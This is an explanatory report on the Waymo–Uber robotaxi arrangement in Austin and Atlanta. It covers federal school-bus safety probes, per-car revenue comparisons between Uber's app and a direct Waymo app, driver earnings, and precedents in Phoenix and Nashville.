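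In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a "recall query" covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, which will examine whether the November 2025 update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The Austin district, however, had counted 19 violations by 20 November 2025 and only five more by mid-January, so NHTSA is evidently counting a different set of incidents. The Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency keeps both its total and the number Waymo reported confidential.

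Both federal investigations remain open, and neither has reached a conclusion about the update. NHTSA could still press for a new or wider recall. Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first case in Waymo's own filing.

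### Uber's public criticism

While Uber was offering Waymos to its customers in Austin and Atlanta, its executives were publicly criticising how robotaxis drive. In April 2026 Praveen Neppalli, Uber's chief technology officer, posted a video of a Waymo overtaking a bus in the wrong lane and trying to squeeze between the bus and his car. Neppalli said he was a "big fan of AVs" but added that "edge cases matter". Begeek's *Waymo veut prendre ses distances avec Uber* (2026) reports that he also called the car's behaviour frightening.

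On an earnings call in May, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, criticised how some robotaxis behave in school zones and during emergencies, Begeek reports. He didn't name Waymo, but listeners would probably have understood that he meant it, because the Austin cases were already under federal investigation.

Unlike the complaints in the Financial Times, these remarks are on the record, and good evidence supports the school-zone criticism. The video is weaker evidence, because it shows a single manoeuvre and reportedly comes from San Francisco, where Waymo competes with Uber and takes its own bookings. Uber also had a commercial reason to draw attention to such mistakes, since it argues that a hybrid network is more dependable than a service with only robotaxis. But the criticism put Uber in an awkward position, because its customers in Austin might reasonably have asked why it kept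 sending them Waymo's cars if it thought they were unsafe near schools.

### What a separate app could fix

Direct booking would remove the uncertainty about which car will come, the problem Mawakana described in the November interview. Riders' complaints would also go straight to Waymo. Most of the other disputes depend on who looks after the cars and how the cars drive, which a new app wouldn't necessarily change.

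If Waymo launched its app in January 2028 but left the fleet with Uber and Avomo, dirty cars could remain a problem because the same people would be cleaning them. To set the cleaning standard itself and replace a contractor that didn't meet it, Waymo would need its own depots or its own contract with a fleet operator, as it has with Avis in Dallas.

Waymo could also decide where its empty cars wait, at least those that serve only its own app. That might prevent a repeat of what happened on Battleview Drive, and neighbours would at least know which company to call. But Waymo wouldn't necessarily make better decisions. Uber doesn't dispatch Waymo's cars in San Francisco, yet Reist mentions that they caused gridlock there on 4 July 2026, after which the mayor asked members of Congress to regulate them. The overlap in early 2028 could even make matters worse for a few months if both companies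 send instructions to the same fleet.

Waymo already largely decides how many cars each city has. Using its own app in Austin and Atlanta might give it more reason to add cars there, though Uber would not necessarily get any of them.

Bad weather would inconvenience riders more in Waymo's app than in Uber's, because Waymo has no human drivers to send when a storm halts the robotaxis.

A separate app would not stop Waymo's cars from driving past school buses, because Waymo already controls the driving software and the remote assistance. The car that drove past a bus on East Oltorf Street had no passenger on board, so the choice of app would have made no difference.

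## How the money works

With its own app, Waymo would keep the whole fare for each trip in Austin and Atlanta, but it would have to find its own riders. Whether it earned more would depend mostly on how many trips each car made without Uber's customers.

### What the companies have disclosed

Waymo and Uber have not published their payment terms. When the Atlanta service opened in June 2025, both declined to say how they split the revenue. They also have not disclosed who pays for the cleaning, charging and repairs that Uber arranges.

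The only public part of the financial arrangement is what riders pay, which is the same whether they get a Waymo or a human driver. Much of the fare goes to the driver on a human-driven trip, while on a Waymo trip it has to cover Waymo's share, the depot work and whatever Uber keeps.

Uber might keep a percentage of each fare and pass the rest to Waymo. Or it might pay Waymo a fixed sum for each car, which would lose Uber money on quiet days and make it money on busy ones. Uber could cover the cost of the depots from its share or bill Waymo for it.

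The best clue to the deal's finances is Uber's complaint that it had "unsustainable economics", according to Bloomberg's reporting, which Popa summarises. Uber would be unlikely to say that if it earned a generous commission and had few costs. Perhaps the commission is small, depot costs take up most of it, or Uber guaranteed Waymo a minimum payment. But Uber was in a dispute with Waymo at the time, and the published accounts include no figures.

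Uber has little room to absorb extra costs. Its *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) give a record operating margin of 7.7% for its ride business. If Uber measures that margin against total bookings, as it does for the whole company, it makes about $1.54 on a $20 ride. An extra couple of dollars for cleaning and charging could eliminate that profit. The $1.54 is what remains after expenses, so it doesn't show how much commission Uber takes.

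### Why an idle car is expensive

Uber's human drivers bring their own cars, and many go home when business is slow. A robotaxi costs its owner money all day, even when it's empty, so robotaxi companies care a lot about utilisation, the share of a car's available time spent carrying passengers. But a company that buys too few cars loses fares and annoys customers, as Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026) points out.

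The research firm Sacra estimates in *Booking.com of robotaxi* that companies like Waymo have to finance vehicles costing between $50,000 and $175,000 each. If a car lasted five years (a figure invented for illustration), the most expensive one would cost $96 a day, or $4 a trip at 24 trips a day and $8 at 12. The cheapest would cost $1.14 a trip at 24 trips a day and $2.28 at 12.

Waymo's sixth-generation hardware costs less than $20,000 per car, half as much as the previous generation, and has 42% fewer sensors, according to Electrek's *Former Uber CEO says Waymo ‘obviously’ ahead of Tesla in robotaxi race*. That price seems to cover the self-driving equipment but not the car. The Jaguars in Austin use the older generation, so their equipment presumably cost about $40,000. Spread over five years, the $20,000 saving is about $11 a day, which one extra daily trip could easily bring in.

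Sacra's *Waymo trades fares for demand* puts Waymo's utilisation at about 35% and suggests that real profitability depends on raising it towards 55% and cutting the cost of the cars. A car available 20 hours a day would have to carry passengers for eleven hours instead of seven. Waymo's national totals work out at about 18 trips per vehicle per day, so the average passenger ride would have to last more than 23 minutes to fill even seven hours. The 35% estimate may therefore be too high, or may include time spent driving to pickups.

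### Comparing the two apps

A simple formula shows what Waymo gives up and what it gains by leaving Uber's app. For each car, each day, Waymo earns:

Through Uber: n_U × (f(1 − c) − v)

Through its own app: n_D × (f − v) − a

Here n_U and n_D are the numbers of trips in each app, f is the fare, c is Uber's commission, v is the running cost of a trip, and a is the daily cost per car of attracting riders through means such as advertising and discounts. The formula leaves out the price of the car, which is the same in both cases.

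Take some invented numbers: a $20 fare, a 20% commission, a running cost of $6 per trip, 24 trips a day through Uber, and $30 a day to win riders. Uber would keep $4 of each fare, leaving Waymo $10 after running costs:

24 × ($20 × 0.8 − $6) = $240

In its own app, Waymo would make $14 on each trip and subtract the $30 from the total. It would earn $236 with 19 trips and $250 with 20, so it could lose four of its 24 daily trips and still come out ahead.

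The answer changes quite a lot with the commission and the cost of winning riders. This table shows how many direct trips a car would need to beat 24 trips through Uber:

| Uber's commission | Winning riders costs nothing | $30 a day | $60 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| 20% | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| 30% | 14 | 16 | 19 |

Every ten percentage points of Uber's commission are worth $48 a day per car, as much as between three and four trips booked directly with Waymo. If Uber takes 10% and Waymo has to spend $60 a day per car on finding riders, Waymo would lose money by switching even if it kept every trip. If Uber takes 30%, Waymo could spend the same amount and lose five trips a day per car without being worse off.

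Waymo may not need to spend much at first, since people who use its app in other cities already want to use it in Austin and Atlanta. But it will probably have to spend something. Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight* (2026), a document for investors, reports that robotaxi services in San Francisco spent steadily more on promotions through 2025.

Waymo could also set its own fares, which might matter more than the commission. Uber estimates that robotaxi trips cost at least 15% more than an equivalent UberX in San Francisco, but about 20% less in Los Angeles. If Waymo could charge 15% more in Austin, the $20 fare would become $23 and it would need only 16 direct trips to beat Uber's app. If it had to charge 20% less, as in Los Angeles, the fare would fall to $16 and it would need 28 trips. Tesla's low prices probably make it harder to charge a premium in Austin.

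Depot costs could also reverse the result, so the comparison depends on what Uber provides in return for its commission. The example assumes that Waymo pays the full $6 running cost in both apps. If Uber used its commission to pay for cleaning and charging, which make up half of that cost, Waymo would earn $312 a day through Uber and would need 25 direct trips to do better.

From January 2028, Waymo might be able to let each car take bookings from both its own app and Uber's. The car could serve Waymo's customers first and accept Uber's when it would otherwise be idle. With 16 direct trips and eight Uber trips a day, it would earn $274, more than from 24 Uber trips or 20 direct ones.

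### Uber's case for a hybrid network

Demand for rides varies widely by day and hour. Uber reports that in Austin, a typical Monday has about 45% of Saturday's demand, and the quietest times of day have about 5% of the week's peak. Uber argues that robotaxis should therefore handle the steady part of the demand and human drivers the peaks.

Suppose an area gets 100 ride requests in its busiest hour and five in its quietest, and each car can complete two trips an hour. A company with only robotaxis would need 50 of them to serve everyone at the peak, and 47 would be idle in the quietest hour. A hybrid network could run ten robotaxis and leave the other 80 peak requests to human drivers. Those ten would be busy for much of the week, though most would still be idle in the quietest hour.

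Uber told Axios that it can send AVs to deliver food when few people want rides. S&P Global (2026) also says Uber could keep AVs running nearly around the clock by mixing passengers and deliveries. But it cautions that all robotaxis will likely have quiet hours and drive empty between fares, and it says only that Uber's data "may" help.

Uber can shorten a Waymo's empty drives between riders by sending human drivers to distant requests and saving the Waymo for someone nearby. If an average trip takes 15 minutes, a robotaxi that spends five minutes reaching each rider can complete three trips in a busy hour, while one that spends ten minutes can complete only 2.4. Waymo's own app has no human drivers, so it has to send a Waymo to a distant rider or turn the rider away.

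This may explain Uber's estimate that robotaxis reach riders about 25% faster in Austin and Atlanta than in other major markets. Faster pickups save the car's owner time, but the figure is less impressive as a measure of service, because riders too far from a Waymo often get a human driver and aren't counted in the average.

Waymo doesn't have to serve peak demand, which weakens Uber's argument. It could keep its fleet small enough to stay busy and leave the remaining riders to Uber. Human drivers would still cover Saturday night in Austin, and Waymo would lose only the fares it had no cars for. Uber would presumably answer that people who can't get a Waymo on Saturday will stop opening Waymo's app on Monday, when Waymo needs them. That is plausible, and Uber says its experience shows that reliability, combined with competitive prices, matters most to customers in the long run. Yet Waymo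 won a quarter of the San Francisco market while often charging more and taking longer to arrive.

The Next Web argued in August 2026 that Waymo had shown that a robotaxi company can own its cars and also deal directly with riders. Khosrowshahi replied that Uber's own business was still "really strong" in San Francisco and Phoenix, where Waymo has operated for years. That may reassure Uber's shareholders, but it doesn't show that Waymo needs Uber and, if anything, suggests that the two can grow separately in the same city.

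Uber's better answer is that San Francisco is unusual. The city is dense and rich, its trips are short, and its weather is mild. Uber estimates that a robotaxi in Los Angeles makes about half as many trips a day as one in San Francisco, despite lower prices. Austin and Atlanta are spread out too, so Waymo can't assume it will match its San Francisco results there.

Bad weather gives riders more reason to use Uber than it gives Waymo. Uber reports that it took autonomous vehicles off its network in Austin, Atlanta and Dallas during storms in January 2026, at its partners' request, with no noticeable effect on customers. Human drivers presumably took those trips, but Waymo earns nothing from a parked car, whether it offers rides through Uber's app or its own.

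### "Busier than 99% of Austin drivers"

The best-known evidence for Uber's case comes from its *Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 7 May, two months after the Austin launch. A JPMorgan analyst asked how busy the Waymos in Austin were compared with those in Waymo's other markets. Khosrowshahi compared them with Uber's drivers instead, saying the average Waymo in Austin was "busier than 99% of Austin drivers" in trips per day. Uber had about 100 of the cars at the time.

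The statement is decent evidence that Uber found the cars plenty of riders from the start. It is much weaker evidence about utilisation, the share of working time spent carrying passengers, because a robotaxi can work for most of the day while many drivers work only a few hours. Suppose a Waymo makes 24 trips in 20 hours and a driver makes 12 trips in six hours, with each trip lasting 15 minutes. The Waymo makes twice as many trips, but its utilisation is only 30%, compared with 50% for the driver.

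Khosrowshahi didn't explain which drivers were in the comparison. If it included people who drove for an hour after work, beating 99% of them was not very hard. He also described how busy the cars were when "available for rides", so the average may have left out cars that were charging or under repair. Trips per day also doesn't measure fares, distances, empty miles or the cost of running the car.

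A fleet of 100 is also easier to keep busy than a fleet of 1,000. In a city full of Uber customers, Uber could give so few cars the most convenient requests and leave the rest to human drivers. Khosrowshahi said at the time that Uber's aim in Austin was to make each ride go well, not necessarily to increase the total number of trips.

### Later figures on trips and fares

In November 2025, Khosrowshahi was "quite confident" he could show that AVs could earn more per day on Uber than elsewhere, according to Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), but he gave no number. In February 2026, Uber estimated that each car in Austin and Atlanta was making about 30% more trips per day than cars in other major AV markets, and more than twice as many as those in Los Angeles. Uber based its estimates for the other markets (San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix) on filings with California's regulator,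 data from other companies and outside reports.

This is much closer to the comparison the JPMorgan analyst asked for, and it can go straight into the formula. If a car makes 24 trips a day through Uber, and that is 30% more than it would make through Waymo's own app, then the direct figure is 24 ÷ 1.3, or about 18.5 trips. Waymo would earn about $228 a day from its own app, compared with $240 through Uber at a 20% commission or $192 at a 30% commission. So even if Uber's estimate is exactly right, the better choice for Waymo depends on the commission, which isn't public.

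The 30% probably overstates what Uber adds. Uber's estimates imply that a car in San Francisco makes about twice as many trips as one in Los Angeles, which puts San Francisco fairly close to Austin and Atlanta. Most of the advantage must then come from the comparison with Los Angeles and Phoenix. Los Angeles also has far more Waymos per square mile than Austin, according to September 2026 counts, so its cars compete more for riders. Waymo's Austin cars have mostly stayed on city streets and don't go to the airport, which favors shorter trips, and a car can make more of those in a day.

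Uber answers the point about small fleets by reporting that trips per car stayed "remarkably stable" as it added vehicles and expanded the service areas. It also expected to do even better once riders could book an AV directly in the Uber app, an option it later said Waymo had decided to leave out.

Waymo's national average of about 18 trips per vehicle per day is close to the 18.5 in the example, but this is partly luck. The 24 is a made-up figure, and the national fleet includes Austin and Atlanta as well as any cars that were off the road.

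Outside estimates of fares and margins are rougher. Sacra's *Waymo sells predictability over price* puts a Waymo ride at about $20 and an Uber or Lyft ride at $17. Sacra also estimates that companies like Waymo keep roughly 60% of the fare after per-trip costs. At that margin, the running cost in the example would be $8 instead of $6, and Waymo would need 19 direct trips to beat Uber's app instead of 20.

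Sacra's numbers don't fit together very well, however. Its *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* estimates annualised revenue of $355 million in February 2026 and 500,000 paid rides a week by April. That works out to less than $14 a ride, or about $17 using the 400,000 weekly rides that Electrek reported earlier in the year. Sacra may also have counted only Waymo's share of the fares in Austin and Atlanta, which would lower the average.

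### Driver pay

When a Waymo takes a trip that a human driver would otherwise have made, that driver loses a fare. Drivers could still earn more overall if the robotaxis attracted enough new customers, and Uber says roughly this has happened.

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union disagrees, and its members report lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits between rides since Waymo arrived in June 2025, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). The union's Liza Ramsey asked the city council in August for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to fund training and grants for displaced drivers. In the worked example, a $1 fee would cost Waymo $24 a day per car, a tenth of what it earns through Uber.

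The union has no combined data on its members' incomes. Ramsey told Axios that drivers share stories and screenshots of their earnings in a WhatsApp group, and acknowledged that petrol, insurance and maintenance costs could also have played a part. Drivers whose pay has fallen are more likely to post, so the posts can show that some drivers are struggling but not how common this is or whether Waymo is the cause.

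Some of the income losses drivers report are hard to blame on Waymo alone. In FOX 5 Atlanta's July story *Uber drivers in Atlanta report earnings slashed in half*, drivers said their earnings had halved in a year and blamed the companies' algorithms as well as the robotaxis. At a rally that month, Bhupendra Chouhan told WSB-TV that his income had dropped 40% since 2020, which was five years before the Atlanta launch.

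In Austin, Waymo accounted for about 20% of Uber's rides during one week in March 2025. If it took the same share in Atlanta, and neither demand nor the number of drivers changed, the average driver there would lose roughly a fifth of their trips. Drivers who worked mainly in the busiest parts of the Waymo area could lose more.

On Uber's November 2025 earnings call, Khosrowshahi said that drivers' hourly earnings had grown faster in Austin than in the rest of the country, but that it was "too soon to tell" whether the robotaxis had anything to do with the city's growth. In February 2026, Uber reported that both the number of drivers and their average hourly earnings had risen over the year in Austin and Atlanta, and credited the hybrid network. It didn't publish the earnings figures or explain why its view had changed since November.

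It also didn't define an hour. If Uber counts only the time a driver spends on trips, longer waits wouldn't show up, and Uber and the union could both be right. If a driver used to spend six hours of an eight-hour shift on trips, at $30 an hour, and now spends four and a half, at $31, hourly earnings on trips would have risen by 3%, but the day's pay would have fallen from $180 to $139.50.

By June 2026, Khosrowshahi had told Fast Company that Uber was recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, partly to protect existing drivers' earnings, Axios reports. He told a podcast that drivers in those cities were "making more money". If so, reduced recruitment may be part of the reason. The reduction also suggests that robotaxis are taking some work that new drivers would have done, a loss that wouldn't appear in existing drivers' average earnings.

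Uber is more open about the risk to jobs when it talks to governments. Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) reports that the company now acknowledges this risk. In a statement to FOX 5 Atlanta, Uber called for "guardrails to prevent worker displacement" and a gradual transition that preserves drivers' earnings. Waymo has offered to create a $20 million fund for displaced drivers and argues that robotaxis will create jobs looking after the cars.

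Drivers elsewhere expect similar losses. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) summarises a Nashville Scene article that predicted lower incomes for drivers there after Waymo's launch. The article also cited university research suggesting that robotaxis may not replace all drivers soon.

Uber has records that could settle much of the argument in Atlanta. It could compare drivers' weekly pay and waiting times inside and outside the Waymo area, before and after June 2025. The comparison would be imperfect because drivers who lose work downtown can move to the suburbs and compete for trips there. The union has asked for more data reporting along with its proposed fee.

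## Waymo's own app and its other partners

In most of its cities, Waymo takes bookings only through its own app. Austin and Atlanta are the only places where riders can't use that app. In Nashville they can choose between Waymo's app and Lyft's.

| How riders book a Waymo | Cities in late 2026 | Cars there on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's app only | San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami, Dallas, Orlando, Houston, San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa, Las Vegas | About 3,200 |
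| Waymo's app or Lyft's | Nashville | Over 100 |
| Uber's app only | Austin, Atlanta | Over 500 |

The fleet sizes come from the breakdown that Herger reproduced. They leave out Las Vegas, which opened two weeks later and at first served only the area around the Strip (Chen, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*, 2026). Las Vegas brings the total to 15 cities, though Bloomberg still counted 14 in November. On either count, more than four fifths of Waymo's cars operate in places where no other company's app offers them.

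In late October, Waymo expanded in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, according to Lambert. All five have Waymo's own app. That is weak evidence that Waymo prefers to grow where it has its own customers, because 13 of its 15 cities have the app, all but Austin and Atlanta. Five cities picked at random would all have it 43% of the time.

### Phoenix, where both apps ran together

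Phoenix was the only city where people could order a Waymo through both Waymo's app and Uber's, as Popa noted in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (2026). Phoenix is therefore the closest precedent for how Austin and Atlanta may look in early 2028.

In May 2023, Waymo announced a multi-year agreement to put "a set number" of its cars on Uber's platform in Phoenix for passenger rides and Uber Eats deliveries. Waymo's service area there already covered more than 180 square miles, and riders could still use Waymo's own app.

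The rides began in October 2023, and matching worked much as it does in Austin today. Waymo didn't depend on Uber for customers. It had launched its Phoenix-area service five years earlier, and according to Waymo, it was providing more than 10,000 rides a week there by the time Uber joined, including over a thousand to or from the airport.

The food deliveries ended in May 2025 and the rides in May 2026, as Insurance Journal reported in *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026). Neither company announced the end of the rides. Riders noticed that Waymos had disappeared from Uber's app, and both companies confirmed that the rides had ended when TechCrunch asked in late June.

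Uber told TechCrunch that the contract had reached its end date, according to Quartz (2026). The dates support this, since the rides stopped three years after the companies announced the agreement, but the expiry doesn't explain why the companies didn't renew the contract. Uber also described Phoenix as "an intentionally limited deployment" of just over a dozen cars, and said the experience had helped it set up faster in Austin and Atlanta.

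Waymo called the project "a productive pilot" that had completed hundreds of thousands of trips. It said it had returned the cars to its own Phoenix fleet, which also makes deliveries for DoorDash and carries public transit passengers for Via. Neither company mentioned a disagreement or said whether it had wanted to continue.

Lack of demand was probably not the reason. If 13 cars made 200,000 trips between October 2023 and May 2026, each averaged about 16 a day, close to Waymo's current national average of 18. The real average could be higher, because the fleet had fewer than a dozen cars at first and "hundreds of thousands" of trips could mean more than 200,000.

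### What Phoenix can predict

Phoenix shows that both apps can offer Waymos in the same city for years. It also shows that Waymo will let an Uber contract lapse once it can reach riders without Uber, which it should be able to do in Austin and Atlanta by May 2028. Uber's customers in those cities may also get little notice.

Phoenix is weak evidence of how many riders in Austin and Atlanta would follow Waymo to its own app. Uber had a dozen Waymo cars in Phoenix, equal to less than 3% of the 500 or more that Waymo now has there, and most of Waymo's customers in the city already booked directly. In Austin and Atlanta, every customer comes through Uber. Uber also lost very little business when the Phoenix cars left. If it lost the more than 500 cars in Austin and Atlanta, it would lose much more business and its depots would have less work.

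The Phoenix program also did not test whether two apps can share the same cars. Uber described its dozen cars there as "dedicated to the program", so each app seems to have had its own supply. Phoenix would be a good guide to early 2028 if Waymo leaves the existing fleet with Uber and brings in new cars for direct booking, but Nashville is a better guide if both apps draw on one fleet.

### Lyft in Nashville

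In Nashville, Waymo started with its own app and added Lyft's later. Lyft (2025) announced the deal in September 2025. Its subsidiary Flexdrive would maintain the cars and run the depot, and riders would first book through Waymo. Fortune (2025) reported that Lyft's customers would get access later, but that Waymo wouldn't say when.

In April 2026, Waymo began inviting riders into a 60-square-mile service area in Nashville (Waymo, 2026). It opened the app to everyone there on 25 June, after carrying tens of thousands of people from its interest list, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

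Lyft customers in Nashville got access to Waymo's cars in September. They can be matched with one when they order a Standard, Priority Pickup, Wait & Save or Extra Comfort ride, at no extra cost, as Alvarez explained in *Lyft riders in Nashville can now be matched with Waymo robotaxis* (2026). Lyft customers still don't know whether they will get a Waymo, but anyone who wants to be sure of one can use Waymo's app instead. This solves the "crapshoot" that Mawakana complained of without ending the partnership.

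The Next Web's *Waymo robotaxis go live on the Lyft app in Nashville* calls Nashville the first city where Waymo runs on two apps at once. Phoenix came earlier, though Nashville does seem to be the first where two apps share the same cars. The article reports that the companies assign rides "dynamically across the two platforms", but doesn't explain who gets the car when someone in each app wants the same one. Waymo could favour its own customer, the closer one or the one who would pay more. With fewer than two cars per square mile at the start of September, this must happen fairly often.

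The two companies' interests also partly conflict, because Lyft's subsidiary has to clean and charge cars that Waymo uses to compete with Lyft for riders. Lyft is presumably paid for that work whichever app takes the booking, which would give it a reason to do the work well, but the terms are private. The shared service is three months old, and neither company has published how many trips come through each app.

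### Avis, Moove and the fleet work

In Dallas, Waymo uses the car rental company Avis only as a fleet operator. Waymo (2025) announced in July 2025 that Avis would provide the depots, maintain the cars and prepare them for service, while riders booked in the Waymo app. Avis Budget Group (2025) added that Waymo would stay responsible for the driving system's testing and performance. The companies said they intended to expand to more cities together.

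Moove, a company that manages vehicle fleets, has a similar role. Waymo (2024) announced in December 2024 that Moove would take over fleet operations, facilities and charging in Phoenix, and then do the same for a new service in Miami. Moove appears to be unrelated to Moove Cars, the Spanish group behind Avomo. It is also Waymo's fleet partner in London, where Waymo (2025) planned to offer rides through its app in 2026. According to Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, Waymo planned to start commercial service in London in September but still had no permit by the middle of that month.

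| City | Who looks after the cars | Whose app takes bookings | Open to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Avis | Waymo's | Yes |
| Miami | Moove | Waymo's | Yes |
| Phoenix | Moove | Waymo's, and Uber's until May 2026 | Yes |
| London | Moove | Waymo's | Not by mid-September 2026 |
| Nashville | Lyft's Flexdrive | Waymo's and Lyft's | Yes |
| Austin and Atlanta | Uber, through Avomo | Uber's | Yes |

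Waymo can hire another company to wash and charge its cars and still take bookings itself. Austin and Atlanta are the only cities where it gave one company both fleet care and bookings, and agreed not to take bookings itself. That may have been a sensible trade in 2024, because Uber brought customers as well as depots, and Waymo had not yet signed Moove or Avis.

Waymo has published no comparison of how clean or how often available the cars are under each operator, so the newer contracts don't prove that Avis or Moove does the work better than Uber. Avis has also had less to manage, since Dallas had only about 100 cars in September, a third of Austin's fleet. But if Waymo is unhappy with Avis, it can in principle replace the company without losing customers, while replacing Uber in Austin would currently mean losing all its customers there.

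### Fleet, trips and money

Waymo's headline figures were the same in November as in June, at about 4,000 vehicles and more than 500,000 trips a week. Its target was one million trips a week by the end of 2026.

Newer figures from California suggest that the total has grown a little. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in the Bay Area and Los Angeles at the time, so each made roughly 24 trips a day. If all 4,000 of its cars were that busy, the national total would be about 680,000 trips a week. The actual total is probably lower, since many of the other cities are new.

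Herger's estimate of around 4 million rides a month, which would put Waymo much closer to its target, seems to rest on a mistake. Herger assigns 1.4 million monthly rides to the Bay Area alone, but all of California, including Los Angeles, had only slightly more than that in its record month. Spreading the 1.4 million over the Bay Area and Los Angeles fleets gives a national total of about 2.5 million rides a month, or 580,000 a week.

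*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo wanted 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026. At its current average of 125 trips per car per week, that fleet would make the million weekly trips Waymo was aiming for. In early November, Waymo was about halfway to both goals with eight weeks left, so it will almost certainly miss them.

DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) that Waymo intends to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion that it borrowed this autumn. The loan was in addition to the February financing round.

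Adding vehicles fast enough should be much harder for Waymo than paying for them. At Sacra's estimate of $50,000 to $175,000 per vehicle, another 16,000 would cost $0.8 billion to $2.8 billion, plus depots, chargers and staff. Waymo would need more than 1,100 new vehicles a month, but it has recently added fewer than 100 a month, judging by the 3,067 in its December 2025 recall filing and the about 4,000 it had in November.

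The deadline for the 20,000 vehicles falls just before Waymo plans to open its app in Austin and Atlanta. If the two cities kept their present share of the fleet, they would together have about 2,500 cars, five times as many as now. Even if Waymo's fleet grew only half as much as planned, the company could probably supply its own customers there without taking cars from Uber.

### Do riders want to book directly?

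The best evidence that they do is still YipitData's estimate that Waymo had a quarter of the San Francisco market. But that estimate dates from May 2025, and Waymo started early in San Francisco and has by far its largest fleet there.

Newer data from California's regulator covers Waymo's rides in the state but not its market share. Waymo gave 50% more rides there in September than a year earlier. No partner's app offers Waymos in California, so all of this growth came from rides booked directly with Waymo.

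Waymo's rides fell 3% between the second and third quarters, to 4.08 million, because July and August were weak. Hubbard links the dip to a safety-related pause in freeway driving, which lasted more than two months and ended at the end of July. Weekly rides in September were only about 8% above the previous peak, in April.

Waymo's total mileage in California rose 18% over the quarter while rides fell, and the share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard offers several possible reasons, including a fleet that grew faster than demand, cars moving into new territory and a slow recovery from the freeway pause.

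Uber would cite those miles as evidence for a hybrid network, since its customers could have filled some of the empty cars. That may be right for July and August, but the data don't separate cars waiting for ride requests from cars preparing to serve new areas. Uber also hasn't published the equivalent figure for Austin or Atlanta, where its cars might drive just as far without passengers.

Waymo's waiting lists are weaker evidence. Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) that tens of thousands of people signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before the service opened there. Signing up costs nothing, and some of them only wanted to try a driverless car once. Mawakana's remark that riders had asked for a single app is more relevant to Austin and Atlanta, but Waymo hasn't said how many asked, or how often people with its app visit the two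 cities.

### What Waymo needs by January 2028

Waymo already has an app, a driving system that knows both cities and a support team that helps passengers during rides. To take bookings there itself, it still needs:

- cars for its own customers, either new ones or some of those that Uber dispatches now
- depots and chargers, and a fleet operator to run them, unless it keeps Uber and Avomo
- a way to divide the cars between the two apps until May 2028, if they share a fleet
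- staff to deal with lost property, refunds and other complaints that Uber handles today
- prices for both cities, where Waymo rides have so far cost the same as an UberX
- any permits that the two states require of a company taking its own bookings

The depots will probably take longest. Waymo began carrying public riders in Nashville seven months after it announced its deal with Lyft. The companies planned to open the permanent depot, an 80,000-square-foot building with more than 70 full-time jobs, in October 2026, thirteen months after the announcement. Nashville had little more than 100 cars by then. At that pace, Waymo would need to sign a fleet operator for Austin and Atlanta by about June 2027, or sooner if it wanted a large new depot ready on the first day.

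Waymo could save time by keeping Uber's depots for the first few months, while the two companies still have a contract. Uber might welcome the work, as Lyft apparently does. But Uber would have little reason to offer a good price, and Waymo would be launching a rival service that relied on the company it had complained about.

Waymo doesn't strictly need to offer airport trips in Austin and Atlanta, but not offering them would be awkward. It has served Phoenix's main airport since at least 2023, and Mawakana says visitors from other cities are the people who most want to keep using Waymo's app. Many of them will arrive by plane, and they will need another way into town unless Waymo starts serving the airports.

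### Areas that robotaxis don't serve

Uber objects that a service with only robotaxis leaves parts of a city without rides, which is true at present. Waymo covers 150 square miles in Austin, roughly half the city's area, and 50 in Houston, less than a tenth of the city's area. Outside those zones, riders can still get a driver through Uber's app but can't get a ride through Waymo's.

The gap shrinks with time. Waymo's service area in Phoenix grew from about 180 square miles in May 2023 to 350 in September 2026. Waymo isn't proposing to replace Uber, so people on the edge of Austin could still order rides from human drivers in Uber's app after January 2028.

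The objection is stronger if those drivers leave. Trips in the centre are probably their steadiest work, and some may stop driving if Waymo takes more of those trips. Uber would then have fewer drivers to send to the suburbs, where there are no robotaxis to replace them. This could also happen under the present arrangement, because Waymo can take trips from drivers whichever app the rider uses. Direct booking would make it worse only if it brought more robotaxis into the centre, or drew more riders away from human drivers, than Uber's app does.

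Places inside the boundary can also lose service. The Next Web reports that Waymo paused service in five cities in 2026 after its cars repeatedly drove into floodwater and a software update failed to prevent this. During such a pause, Waymo's customers in Austin and Atlanta would still need Uber's or Lyft's app.

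## How Uber is replacing its dependence on Waymo

Uber is signing deals with many self-driving companies and helping to pay for their cars, so it can offer robotaxis whether or not Waymo stays. Few of those cars carry Uber's customers yet, and most of the driverless cars on its platform are probably still Waymos.

### From building the technology to renting it

Uber once tried to build its own driving system. It opened a self-driving unit in Pittsburgh in 2015, later named the Advanced Technologies Group. Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets in 2017, and Uber settled the following year by giving Waymo a small stake in Uber. In March 2018, one of the unit's test cars hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety operator, a person trained to take over the driving, at the wheel.

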